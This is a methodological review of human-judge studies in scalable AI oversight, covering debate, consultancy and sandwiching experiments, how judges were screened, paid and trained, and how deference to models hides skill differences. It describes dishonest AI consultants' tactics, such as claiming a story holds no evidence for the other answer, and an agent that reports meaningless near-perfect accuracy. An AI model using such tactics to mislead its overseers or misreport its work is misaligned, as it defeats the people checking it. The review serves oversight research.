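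Luck also affected who stayed, because the software chose the consultant's side at random in each of the 12 consultancies a person judged during the filtering week. One judge could easily have faced eight dishonest consultants and another four. Khan and colleagues accepted this imbalance because a judge who knew that exactly half the consultants were honest, and had agreed with several in a row, would have reason to distrust the rest. In contrast, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 and balanced true and false claims across participants, which makes individual scores easier to compare.

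For their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired freelancers who had completed a miniature version of the task and whose work a project manager or the lead researcher considered timely, committed and cooperative. They thus selected for disposition, mainly diligence, and accuracy was not a formal criterion.

### Training, practice and repeat hiring

Khan and colleagues' judges had made an average of about 160 judgments by the start of the test phase. They made 48 during training and filtering, and about 112 in seven practice batches over five weeks. They saw correct answers only in the first week, for easier questions about magazine articles. Khan and colleagues wanted to know whether oversight learned on easy questions with known answers would carry over to hard questions without known answers.

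The researchers also used the practice batches to refine the experiment. Between batches, they changed the debaters' models, prompts and word limits and looked at how the judges did. They then ran the final test on new questions but with the same 21 judges. If some of the changes happened to suit these judges in particular, the final accuracy overstates what new judges would achieve. The size of this effect is unknown, but it may be small, because accuracy with fixed debate transcripts was already between 86 and 92 percent in the practice batches.

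Training can also go wrong. During the first weeks, Khan and colleagues showed judges a score designed to reward honest statements of confidence, but many judges concluded that the best strategy was to always claim maximum confidence. The researchers removed the score and had everyone spend one to two hours on an online game that teaches people to match their confidence to their accuracy.

Michael and colleagues trained their judges differently. All 19 participants also worked as debaters, and in the feedback sessions the whole group discussed how to play a dishonest consultant and how to expose one. One tip for consultants was to claim that the story contained no evidence for the other answer. A judge who has heard or used this tip knows what to look for. Few overseers of a real AI system would have comparable experience of its tactics.

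Six of the paper's seven authors were also among the 19. They knew the hypothesis, and a judge can see whether one or two people are arguing. Even without intending to favour debate, they might have approached consultants with less patience or more suspicion. The paper's mixed model can't correct for an expectation that several judges share.

Overseers improved modestly with practice in the studies that measured it. In Parrish and colleagues' single-turn study, workers' accuracy rose by about 4 points between their first ten questions and their last ten. The rise was similar in every condition, so it would have had little effect on the gain. Bowman's participants improved by an average of 0.7 points between the first and second halves of their work with the model. They answered all the assisted questions before the unassisted ones, so any practice effect would have reduced the measured gain.

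Rehiring experienced judges saves training time, and the five workers in the NYU coding pilots needed little new instruction. They may also have brought old habits with them. In Khan's experiments, everything a judge could use was in the transcript. The coding pilots provided a search engine, but the judges visited less than one website per session on average. Newcomers might have used it just as little, but a study that hires only experienced judges can't test that.

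### What the pay rewards

Parrish and colleagues combined low basic pay with a generous bonus to discourage guessing. They calculated that a worker who took 90 seconds per question and got 65 percent right would earn $16.40 an hour. But each question has only two possible answers, so someone who guesses gets the bonus about half the time and earns an average of 35 cents per question. At 20 seconds per question, that comes to $63 an hour for as long as the questions last. The pay scheme rewards speed more than accuracy, so deterring guessing depends on the catch trials, which are questions planted to expose inattentive people.

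Incentives can change the results without changing anyone's ability. In the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues at first made it worthwhile for judges to answer when they were at least 60 percent sure, and later raised this threshold to 75 percent. Abstentions on the first judgment rose from 8 to 23 percent among judges who saw no arguments, and from 7 to 26 percent among those who did. Accuracy on answered questions did not change significantly. The judges therefore look worse under the new rule only if abstentions count as errors.

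Michael's judges received the same hourly pay whatever their score, and a leaderboard was supposed to motivate them. Many of their mistakes came from ending a debate too soon. The researchers suspected they had overlooked that the effort of judging another round, on top of the small score penalty, discouraged judges from continuing.

In their first study, Recchia and colleagues found no significant effect of telling participants about a £6 bonus, and no one earned it. In their second study, they changed both the pay and the instructions between the two waves of participants. The first wave could earn $100 for explaining their reasoning, and the second could earn up to $675 for correct answers. Any difference between the waves could come from the money, the instructions or the people.

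### Who stays to the end

In Parrish and colleagues' single-turn study, only 102 of the 194 workers completed at least ten questions in each condition. Pay depended on accuracy, so people who found the task hard had less reason to stay. At 90 seconds per question, a worker who was right 80 percent of the time would earn $18.80 an hour, and one who was right half the time would earn $14. An average over all answers therefore gives the most weight to workers who liked the task enough to continue.

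The two-turn study also seems to have lost judges. Sixteen had passed the pilot, but Parrish and colleagues report a statistical test with 12 error degrees of freedom, which implies 13 judges with complete data in a design where every judge works under every condition.

Higher pay and closer contact seem to reduce dropout, though these studies also differ in other ways. Khan's 21 judges made 953 of the 987 judgments requested in the test phase, or 97 percent. In the first wave of Recchia's second study, 67 of 70 people finished 48 questions over several weeks. The main mixed model for the full study excluded nine of the 106 people because they did not answer questions about their professional and language background. A second version without those variables included everyone and gave the same pattern of results.

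Recchia and colleagues also allowed substitutions, and at least one participant passed the work to someone else, who may not have done the trial task that qualified the original participant. If a substitution occurs, a statistical model that treats all 48 answers as one person's will give a wrong estimate of how much overseers differ.

### Do the platforms differ?

None of the studies in the table ran the same task on two platforms, so differences between platforms are hard to separate from differences in design. Recchia's two studies come closest. After the first, Recchia and colleagues noted that people on sites like Prolific may vary in commitment, and that seven minutes per question may have been too little. For the second, they moved to Upwork, screened for commitment, paid far more and asked for about 20 minutes of online research per question.

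Final accuracy was 71 percent in the first study, and 73 and 74 percent in the two groups of the second. The AI's answers were right 75 percent of the time in both studies. The second study used a different AI model and a different procedure, so the increase of 2 or 3 points doesn't measure platform quality. Still, more committed participants with more time did no better than they would have by always accepting the AI's answer.

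In the Parrish studies, arguments helped neither a broad group on Mechanical Turk nor the best half of a group from Upwork, so careless crowd workers are probably not the whole explanation for the negative results.

Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection and found that debate did help. They attribute the difference to longer debates, judges being able to ask questions, and judges having no access to the story. They don't list the fact that most of their judges were competitive debaters. Khan's positive result also came from a group that had passed several rounds of selection. The format may well be the main reason, but these studies differ in both format and judges. Testing Michael's format with lightly screened crowd workers would help separate the two.

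### Participants who secretly use AI

When a participant asks a chatbot the question, the experiment is no longer testing that participant as an overseer. The effect on the measured gain from an oversight protocol depends on which groups do this. Suppose people are right 50 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the protocol, a gain of 25 points. If 30 percent of the unassisted group secretly use a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time, unassisted accuracy rises to 62 percent and the gain falls to 13 points. If 30 percent of both groups do so, the gain falls only to 17.5 points.

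Parrish et al. and Bowman et al. had little reason to worry that overseers would cheat by using a chatbot, because they ran their studies before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Bowman et al. could not fully rule out that the two people they removed had cheated in some other way.

The unassisted scores in Recchia and colleagues' first study give a rough upper limit on the share of answers that secretly came from AI. Participants' initial answers, given before they talked to the model, were right 55 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 51 to 58). If honest participants scored at chance and secret users of a similar model were right 75 percent of the time, 20 percent of the answers would have come from AI. The top of the interval corresponds to 32 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because some people knew something about the subject and everyone was about to be given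 a model, so they had less reason to use one secretly.

In the second study, Recchia and colleagues told participants not to use generative AI and had them record their screens while they researched. A recording makes it harder to cheat and lets researchers check afterwards, but it doesn't show what participants do on a second device. The rule is harder to follow now that search engines display AI-written answers above their results.

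Withholding the source text gives better protection against judges using a language model to answer for them. Khan and colleagues' judges answered questions about stories they could not see. GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model of the time, was right only 48 percent of the time when given just the question and the two answers. Pasting in the debate wouldn't have helped either, because GPT-4-Turbo reached 76 percent as a judge of debates, compared with 88 percent for people. This suggests that the judges mostly did their own work. But the protection weakens as models improve, and the stories are freely available online, so a model that remembers them or can search for them might answer directly.

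Filters that rely on writing are especially vulnerable to chatbot use. Khan and colleagues rated explanations by writing quality, which was reasonable in 2023, but a worker who has a chatbot write the explanations could now pass more easily than an honest judge who writes clumsily.

### The case for screening and its cost

Careless participants make real effects look smaller. If a protocol adds 10 points for people who do the work, and a fifth of the participants click at random, the measured gain is 8 points. Screening can also make an experiment more realistic, since developers can select and train their overseers, as Irving and Askell noted. AI companies already do this with many of their raters, and Khan's 21 judges are a better model of those raters than unscreened Mechanical Turk workers are.

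Screening narrows the group that a study's result describes, and readers often know little about that group. Khan and colleagues kept 70 percent of their recruits and Parrish and colleagues kept half, but Pareto had vetted Khan's recruits before they entered the study. A developer who wanted to reproduce the judges as well as the protocol would need to know how many people failed at each stage and why.

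Researchers can use data they already collect to get some indication of whether debate helps the people their filter rejects. Khan and colleagues removed nine people, each of whom was supposed to judge 12 debates and 12 consultancies in the filtering week, or 108 of each in total. Comparing their gain from debate with that of the 21 who stayed would need no new participants, but the standard error would be about 7 points or more, so only a large difference would stand out.

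## Sandwiching experiments

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022, with a chat model far weaker than the leading models of 2026. They took questions from MMLU, which consists mostly of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, and from QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension on texts of about 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes for each QuALITY question, so they needed the model to find the relevant passages. Each question in both sets had four possible answers. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 alone.

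| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, weighted vote of four | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote of four | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best prompting method, the model reasoned through each question 20 times and answered from the attempt that a separate scoring model preferred.

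The average gain over working alone was 18.2 points on MMLU and 28.2 on QuALITY. People using the model also beat its own best result by about 10 points on both tasks, which is encouraging because they could not have done so by merely copying its answers.

The gain changes if the overseer is a panel instead of one person. When the researchers combined the four participants' answers in a vote that gave confident people more weight, the gain fell to 12 points on MMLU and rose to 36 on QuALITY. On MMLU, voting added 8.8 points when people worked alone but 2.6 when they had the model. One plausible reason is that people working alone make different mistakes, which a vote can correct, whereas people who consult the same model share some of its mistakes.

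The model also raised people's average confidence on MMLU from 54 to 80 percent, slightly more than accuracy justified. The vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 assisted MMLU questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong. In one published example, a participant wanted to know which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment, and asked about two of the four options as true-or-false questions in separate conversations. The model rejected the correct answer, authoritarian leadership. It also contradicted itself, putting laissez-faire leadership last in one conversation and authoritarian leadership last in the other. Although the technique exposed this contradiction, the participant still chose democratic leadership.

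### The two people left out

These averages leave out one of the five people on each task. The two excluded people had the highest unassisted scores, 84 percent on MMLU and 89 percent on QuALITY, and so did not fit the role of non-expert. Bowman and colleagues called the result a "real but unavoidable selection effect".

The size of the effect depends on the two people's scores with the model, which the results don't include. If they gained nothing, the average gain across all five participants would be four fifths of the published figure, or 14.6 points on MMLU and 22.6 on QuALITY. If they answered every assisted question correctly, the average gains would be 17.8 and 24.8 points. Someone who already scores 84 percent can gain at most 16 points, so removing these two people raised the reported gain whatever they scored with the model.

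Removing the two participants also probably lowered the reported accuracy. If assistance had not improved their scores, assisted accuracy across all five participants would have been 77.1 percent on MMLU and 79.2 percent on QuALITY, both higher than the published figures.

Removing these participants makes sense if the question is whether a model can help people who lack the relevant knowledge, but less sense if the question is how much the model would help the next five people the hiring company sends. The participants did the assisted questions first, so the researchers knew both sets of scores when they decided whom to drop. A separate test beforehand, with a fixed cut-off, would have served the same purpose without letting the researchers choose whom to drop after seeing the scores.

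### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

The simple rule that Recchia and colleagues proposed as a partial explanation of these results leads to a formula. Suppose an overseer knows the answers to a share k of the questions and accepts the model's answer on the rest. If the model is right with probability m, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)m

Neither Bowman et al. nor Recchia et al. published a test of the formula against the average scores. The rough test below uses only the figures in the table.

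Unassisted scores overstate k because they include lucky guesses. If people guess at random among four options whenever they don't know the answer, their unassisted accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. That makes k 0.43 on MMLU, where unassisted accuracy was 57.2 percent, and 0.31 on QuALITY, where it was 48.6 percent. If m is the model's accuracy when asked directly, the formula predicts scores of 75.6 percent on MMLU and 72.0 percent on QuALITY. The observed scores were 75.4 and 76.8 percent.

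The MMLU prediction is remarkably close, but it rests on several assumptions:

- People either know an answer or have no idea, and they can tell which.
- The model is as accurate on the questions they don't know as on the others.
- The two sets of 100 questions were equally hard.
- Talking to the model gives the same accuracy as asking it directly.

The prediction depends heavily on the last assumption. If participants could get the best prompting method's 65.6 percent accuracy from the model, the rule would predict 80.4 percent on MMLU, which is higher than they scored. The calculation therefore shows that the MMLU result doesn't require any skill at evaluating the model's arguments, but not that participants lacked that skill.

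On QuALITY, participants beat the prediction by 4.8 points. Chance could account for part of this, since four people's scores on 100 questions have a standard error of at least 2 points. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the rule would have been of little use on this task, because participants didn't have time to read the whole story and would rarely just know the answer. Participants described asking the model for quotations and then searching the text to check that they were real, which is much closer to what a developer would want an overseer to do.

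Recchia and colleagues tested the explanation using the participants' conversations with the model. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Each extra message was associated with 7 percent lower odds of being right, and accuracy was highest when participants did not consult the model at all. When Bowman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger model, the odds fell by 15 percent per message. On QuALITY, the number of messages made no significant difference in either version.

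This pattern would appear if participants followed the rule, since they would answer at once when they knew the answer and start a conversation when they didn't. It would also appear if they evaluated the model carefully, because hard questions take more discussion and people get more of them wrong. The statistical tests treated 399 conversations as independent although they came from only four people, so the original MMLU result (p = 0.013) is less certain than it looks. The stronger result in the repeat experiment makes chance alone an unlikely explanation, but it is still hard to tell whether participants were following the rule or evaluating the model carefully.

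If the rule is even roughly right, the advantage over the model will shrink as models improve. Subtracting m from the formula leaves k(1 − m), the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. For the MMLU participants, with k at 0.43, the prediction is:

| Model accuracy | Person with model | Gain over working alone | Advantage over the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.2% | 75.6% | 18.4 points | 18.4 points |
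| 75% | 85.7% | 28.5 points | 10.7 points |
| 90% | 94.3% | 37.1 points | 4.3 points |
| 99% | 99.4% | 42.2 points | 0.4 points |

The gain over unassisted accuracy more than doubles, while the person's contribution falls almost to zero. A researcher who reported only the gain would conclude that oversight was improving.

The rule also predicts that the strongest overseers gain the least from the model. The person removed from the MMLU group would know about 79 percent of the answers and reach 91 percent with the model, gaining 7 points compared with 18 for the others.

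### When the participants know very little

In their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose questions on which laypeople would have little knowledge to add. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions and could talk to GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

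All participants first answered without help. Half then read the model's argument for each possible answer before talking to the model, and the other half went straight to the conversation. The researchers expected the opposing arguments to weaken confirmation bias.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55 percent before the conversation to 71 percent after it, still significantly below the model's 75 percent (p = 0.007). Participants who read the opposing arguments reached 73 percent, and those who did not reached 69 percent. The researchers found no significant benefit from the arguments, but the published confidence intervals allow anything from a small loss to a gain of nearly 10 points.

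Participants resisted the model to some extent, moving towards its answer by 0.80 in log-odds when it was wrong and by 1.51 when it was right. In 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, the participant ended up with the correct one. Recchia and colleagues read these 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had argued for the correct answer instead of its original one. Another 12 involved slips, outside help, prior knowledge or no useful information. In the remaining 40, participants exposed contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies.

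So about a fifth of the model's errors led to what looks like successful oversight. But an overall accuracy of 71 percent implies that participants also got wrong about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had answered correctly, which is more than the 72 they got right after the model had answered incorrectly.

Reading both arguments made people move less towards the model overall and made them more accurate when it was wrong. The second result came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. The group without the arguments was better calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the group's greater deference to a model that was usually right. In a study where the model is right three times out of four, people who defer to it do better overall, even if they do worse on the questions it gets wrong.

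The results fit a wider pattern in research on people working with AI. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues cite, covered 106 experiments and found that people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people. When people were better than the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone.

### Skill tests and incentives

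Recchia and colleagues gave participants four tests after the main task. Accuracy correlated weakly with numeracy (r = 0.25) and with skill at judging whether conclusions follow from premises (r = 0.15). It did not correlate significantly with scores on trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, or on a logic puzzle. Numeracy and trick-question scores did not predict the main outcomes in the full statistical models.

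Reasoning skill may still matter, because four questions measure a person's accuracy very poorly. In the earlier example with a true standard deviation of 8 points between overseers, a four-question score has a reliability of 0.12, so even a perfect measure of skill would correlate with it at only √0.12, or 0.35. If overseers in this study varied by a similar amount, a correlation of 0.25 would be quite large. The design also hides differences in skill, because anyone who always accepted the model's original answer would score exactly three out of four, however well they could reason and whether or not they had read the questions.

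The test of financial incentives was also weak, because the £6 bonus did not depend on participants' own accuracy. A participant would earn it if GPT-3.5, after reading one of their conversations and imitating their strategy, improved by at least 10 points on 72 other questions. People can't easily work harder towards a goal like that. No one earned the bonus, and the best result was 84.9 percent, against the model's usual 75. That participant held unusually long conversations, which the researchers think mainly gave the model more chances to reconsider. Luck may also have contributed, since this was the best of 192 attempts.

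### More time and a web browser

The second study was a fairer test of what committed people can do. Its 106 participants each answered 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks. They gave an initial probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer, gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

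The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the control group (p = 0.19). This null result is more informative than the one in the first study. Judging from the published standard deviations, the difference has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so a benefit of more than about 1 point is unlikely for similar participants on these questions.

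The suggestions were partly to blame. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to review the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered incorrectly. The experts thought only 39 percent would lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55 percent.

In the first wave of 67 people, the group with suggestions did significantly worse than the control group, scoring 72 percent against 74. In the second wave, 39 people received revised instructions and a bonus for accuracy, and the group with suggestions scored 75 percent against 74. The control group's score was the same in both waves, which is a reason to doubt that the bonus caused the improvement. The effect of the suggestions differed between waves by 3 or 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2, so chance could also explain the change.

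### Growing confidence in wrong answers

Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. They often wrote that this was because they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One participant who struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, but rising confidence in wrong answers isn't enough to establish a bias. Suppose an AI is right 75 percent of the time, and 20 minutes of research would expose 30 percent of its errors without ever casting doubt on a correct answer. A rational person who finds no contradiction should then raise their confidence from 75 percent to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or about 81 percent. Their confidence would rise for the wrong answers they failed to catch as well as for the right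 ones, because they can't tell them apart.

The better evidence for bias comes from ten additional people who researched the same 48 questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73 percent, about the same as GPT-4, so people who had both online research and GPT-4's answers should have been able to do better than either alone. If the ten people guessed whenever they didn't find the answer, and half their guesses were right, they found the answer to 46 percent of the questions. People who answered when they knew and otherwise deferred to GPT-4 would then score 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.75, or 86.5 percent, compared with the 73 and 74 percent that the assisted groups scored.

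This could mean that participants stopped looking critically once they had seen GPT-4's answer, or that GPT-4 failed on the questions that are also hard to research. If the overlap were complete, the rule would give only 75 percent. Comparing the ten people's answers with GPT-4's errors, question by question, would show how much room for improvement there was.

### How deference hides differences in skill

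The ten people without AI help had nearly the same average accuracy as the assisted participants, but their scores were much more spread out.

| Group | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Online research only (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |
| GPT-4's answer and research | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer, suggestions and research | 73% | 6 points |
| Equally skilled people, chance alone | 73% | 6.4 points |

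Two of the ten scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 assisted participants. Two others scored 50 and 58 percent, lower than 98 percent of those participants.

The last row is the spread expected from chance, calculated with the earlier formula as √(0.73 × 0.27/48). Subtracting the chance variance from the unassisted group's variance leaves a true standard deviation of about 10 points. The assisted groups varied no more than equally skilled people would, and the control group varied less.

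Deference should produce a smaller spread than chance alone would. The formula treats each judgment as independent, with a 73 percent chance of being correct, but people who defer to GPT-4 are all right on the same 36 questions and wrong on the same 12. If everyone always accepted GPT-4's answer, every score would be exactly 75 percent and the standard deviation would be zero. If each person accepted 94 percent of its correct answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones, the average would be 73 percent and the standard deviation 3.7 points, close to the control group's.

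Overseers may be interchangeable only while they defer, but someone who saw only the assisted scores could easily conclude that they are interchangeable in general. If the assisted participants would have varied as much on their own as the ten who worked alone, then GPT-4's answer lowered the scores of the best by around 15 points and raised those of the weakest by around 20. The overseer-by-protocol interaction would then be very large, even though the average gain was about zero.

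The evidence for it is weak. With ten people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from roughly 8 to 22 points. Recchia and colleagues recruited this group separately, without random assignment, and had not planned it when they registered the study. Still, even 8 points is more than the standard deviation in either assisted group. Repeating the comparison with 50 randomly assigned people working alone would be one of the more useful experiments to run on a modest budget.

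Recchia and colleagues also tried to teach GPT-4o to research questions the way the two best people did. They trained it on 72 records of these people's research and had it generate similar research for 362 new questions. The model did no better with this research than when they asked it the questions directly.

### What the published variance figures leave out

The second study is one of the few that report a mixed model's estimate of how much overseers varied. The model's outcome was the probability that a participant gave to the correct answer, in log-odds. Intercepts had a standard deviation of 0.29 across participants and 0.85 across questions, so the variance between questions was almost nine times the variance between participants.

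These figures don't show that the choice of overseers hardly matters. The 0.29 describes a person's average level across the initial and final probabilities. At the start, most people knew little and the average log-odds were only about 0.15, so differences in skill had little room to show. By the end, everyone had seen GPT-4's answer, and deference to it may have made their probabilities more similar. The 0.85 for questions probably largely reflects whether GPT-4 was right, since that pushed everyone's probabilities in the same direction.

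The model also has no term for differences in how much each person improved. Participants' average improvements had standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.51 in the two groups, though part of that variation is chance. The planned t-test, which used one improvement score per person, found that the group with suggestions improved by 0.17 less than the control group, with p = 0.09. The mixed model found almost the same difference, 0.16, but gave p = 0.010. It treats variation in individual improvement as independent noise in each answer, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The t-test is therefore the safer basis for a conclusion about people outside the study.

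### Sandwiching studies in 2026

Few of the newer studies have many human non-experts. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, come closest to a large sandwiching experiment with humans. They don't call their study sandwiching, but it has non-experts, a stronger model and known answers. They collected answers from 420 laypeople on nine sets of questions, including QuALITY, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving its user. On the eight sets in the main analysis, individuals were right 43.5 percent of the time, a majority vote 49.9 percent and GPT-5-mini 68.9 percent.

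In reaching the 43.5 percent score, participants could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely exclusively on AI. The gap between people and the model would probably have been wider without that help.

Xu and colleagues also tested something like the deference rule, using software to decide when to defer. The software compared the model's confidence with the people's and used the human answer only when the model's confidence was low enough. The best version reached 69.3 percent, only 0.4 points above the model alone.

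People's errors overlapped too much with the model's for large gains. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened on about 15.5 percent (0.499 × 0.311). The assumption that a model is equally accurate on the questions people don't know, which made the formula work well for MMLU in 2022, is therefore too optimistic here. Most of the 8.9 points were also unattainable, because neither people's confidence nor the model's reliably indicated who was right.

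In a second condition, used only on questions where the model was least confident, 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers with an explanation of each. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's 37.7. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's first answer was right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 where it was wrong (p = 0.21). Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, and observed that participants tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. However, the two p-values don't test whether the improvements differ. A rough calculation from them puts the difference at 12 points with a standard error of about 8, so it could be due to chance.

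By contrast, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) simulated nearly all of its non-experts. The study follows what it calls the "sandwich" protocol. A user with no software expertise wants a website, and an AI system asks a series of simple multiple-choice questions to work out the requirements. The study scores the resulting document on how many of the user's intended requirements it contains. When GPT-5 wrote the document, the score was 0.503 after an ordinary conversation and 0.670 after the multiple-choice questions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the scores were 0.359 and 0.554, an increase of 54 percent.

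In these experiments, the researchers instructed DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to act as a non-expert user, and used another language model in place of the expert who judges the result. The simulated user had a complete written description of the website it was supposed to want, whereas real customers often discover what they want along the way. All 37 test cases used the same simulator, so they provide about as much evidence about differences between users as 37 conversations with one person would.

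Zhou and colleagues checked the simulator against some real interactions and hired one non-expert to work through ten cases. The documents improved as that person answered more questions, just as they had with the simulator. This suggests that the system can work with a human. But with only one person, there is no variation between overseers to measure, and the researchers list differences between users as future work.

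Other recent studies with human participants look at how people supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies on how to display an agent's actions so that people can spot its mistakes. With the existing detailed display, participants missed small errors that had large consequences. A new design that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. As in Recchia's second study, participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their checking had worked.

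*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) is better suited to studying the overseers themselves. All participants use the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a data analysis that neither a person nor the model could complete adequately alone in 30 minutes. Beforehand, a survey measures their knowledge of the subject, skill with AI, trust in it and willingness to delegate. In one of the task's traps, an agent constructs the outcome it is meant to predict from the same data it uses to make the prediction, then reports near-perfect but meaningless accuracy. After the main task, participants improve a plan and evaluate another analysis without AI. Researchers can then compare how well each person works alone with how well they caught the model's mistakes.

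## Debate experiments with human judges

Four debate studies with human judges drew their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and reached opposite conclusions. In two of them, Parrish and colleagues found that giving people an argument for each answer did not help them choose between the answers, even when the second study added a round of counter-arguments. The other two, by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, found that judges were about 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Each study had different judges, but so much else differed that nobody can say how much of the disagreement comes from the judges.

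### Different baselines

In the single-turn study, workers always had 90 seconds to search the story. In one condition they had nothing else, in another they also saw snippets (short quotations the argument writers had picked to support each answer), and in the debate condition they saw both the snippets and the arguments. Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points.

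A shortage of data can't explain this result. The published dataset has 1,472 questions, and three workers judged each one in each condition, so a difference between conditions has a standard error of about 1 point. The experiment would probably have detected a benefit of 3 or 4 points.

The two-turn study had similar results. Judges had up to five minutes per judgment and worked both with and without the arguments. Excluding abstentions, they were right 81 percent of the time without arguments and 78 percent with both rounds. After the researchers increased the reward for abstaining when unsure, the figure was 83 percent both with and without arguments. The researchers also rated a sample of the arguments, and the average was above 7 out of 10 for both sides, so poor writing isn't an obvious explanation for why the arguments didn't help.

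The choice of baseline may account for much of the disagreement with the later studies. In consultancy, a judge sees only the evidence that one side chooses to quote. In both positive studies, when a consultancy ended in a wrong verdict, the most common problem was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent would have supplied it. In the two negative studies, the comparison condition already included quotations from both sides, so debate could add only the arguments. If Parrish and colleagues had used accuracy with the story alone as their baseline, their debates would have shown a gain of 1 to 5 points.

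Judges' own accounts fit this explanation. Of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire from Khan and colleagues, 81 percent said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding.

### Everything else that changed

| | Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 crowd workers who had passed a reading test | 16 freelancers, the better half of 32 | 19 people, mostly competitive debaters | 21 workers, selected from 30 |
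| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | The same 19 people | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Length | One argument per side | One argument and one counter-argument per side | Until the judge stopped, 2.7 rounds on average | Three rounds |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes | In about half the debates |
| Judge's view of the story | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only |
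| Comparison condition | Story and snippets | Story and snippets | Consultancy | Consultancy |
| Feedback | Answer after each question | Bonus after each question | Answer after each debate, plus group sessions | Answers in the first week only |
| Gain | −5 to −2 points | −3 to 0 points | +10 points | +10 points |

Almost every row differs between the negative and the positive studies, and four results are too few to separate seven possible causes. Some comparisons within the studies are more informative because they change one thing and keep the judges the same.

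Michael and colleagues suggested that their debates helped partly because judges could ask for clarification. Khan and colleagues tested this by having the same judges read some finished debates and take part in others. Accuracy was identical, which counts against the explanation, at least for debates between language models. The time judges have with the story doesn't seem critical either, since limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave nearly the same accuracy in pilots for the single-turn study.

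The quality of the debaters probably matters. Khan and colleagues ran an extra experiment with two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, as debaters. Over 519 judgments, human judges were less accurate than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models.

None of the four studies varied the judges while keeping the format fixed. A direct test would put two kinds of judge through both debate and consultancy and compare how much each gains from debate over consultancy. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two gains, an experiment would need about 2,000 judgments, even if all of them were independent. A difference that size would be as large as the whole effect in the positive studies. Michael and colleagues collected 413 judgments in seven months, and people had to write the arguments for 250 of them. AI debaters make the test much more practical. Khan and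 colleagues, who used them, collected 6,476 human judgments across all their experiments.

### Whether luck in the choice of judges explains the gain

Michael and colleagues compared human and AI debaters in four conditions:

| Condition | Sessions | Accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
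| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

The main result is the difference between the first two rows. A test that treats all 250 judgments as independent gives p = 0.04. But the judgments came from at most 19 people, who judged about eight debates each. Suppose that 5 percent of the variance lies between judges, an intraclass correlation of 0.05. With eight judgments per judge,

design effect = 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.35

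The standard error is then √1.35, or 1.16, times as large. The measured difference is now 1.74 standard errors instead of 2.03, and p rises from 0.04 to about 0.08.

The assumed correlation is realistic. The paper's own mixed model implies a correlation of roughly 0.02 for human debates and 0.09 for human consultancies.

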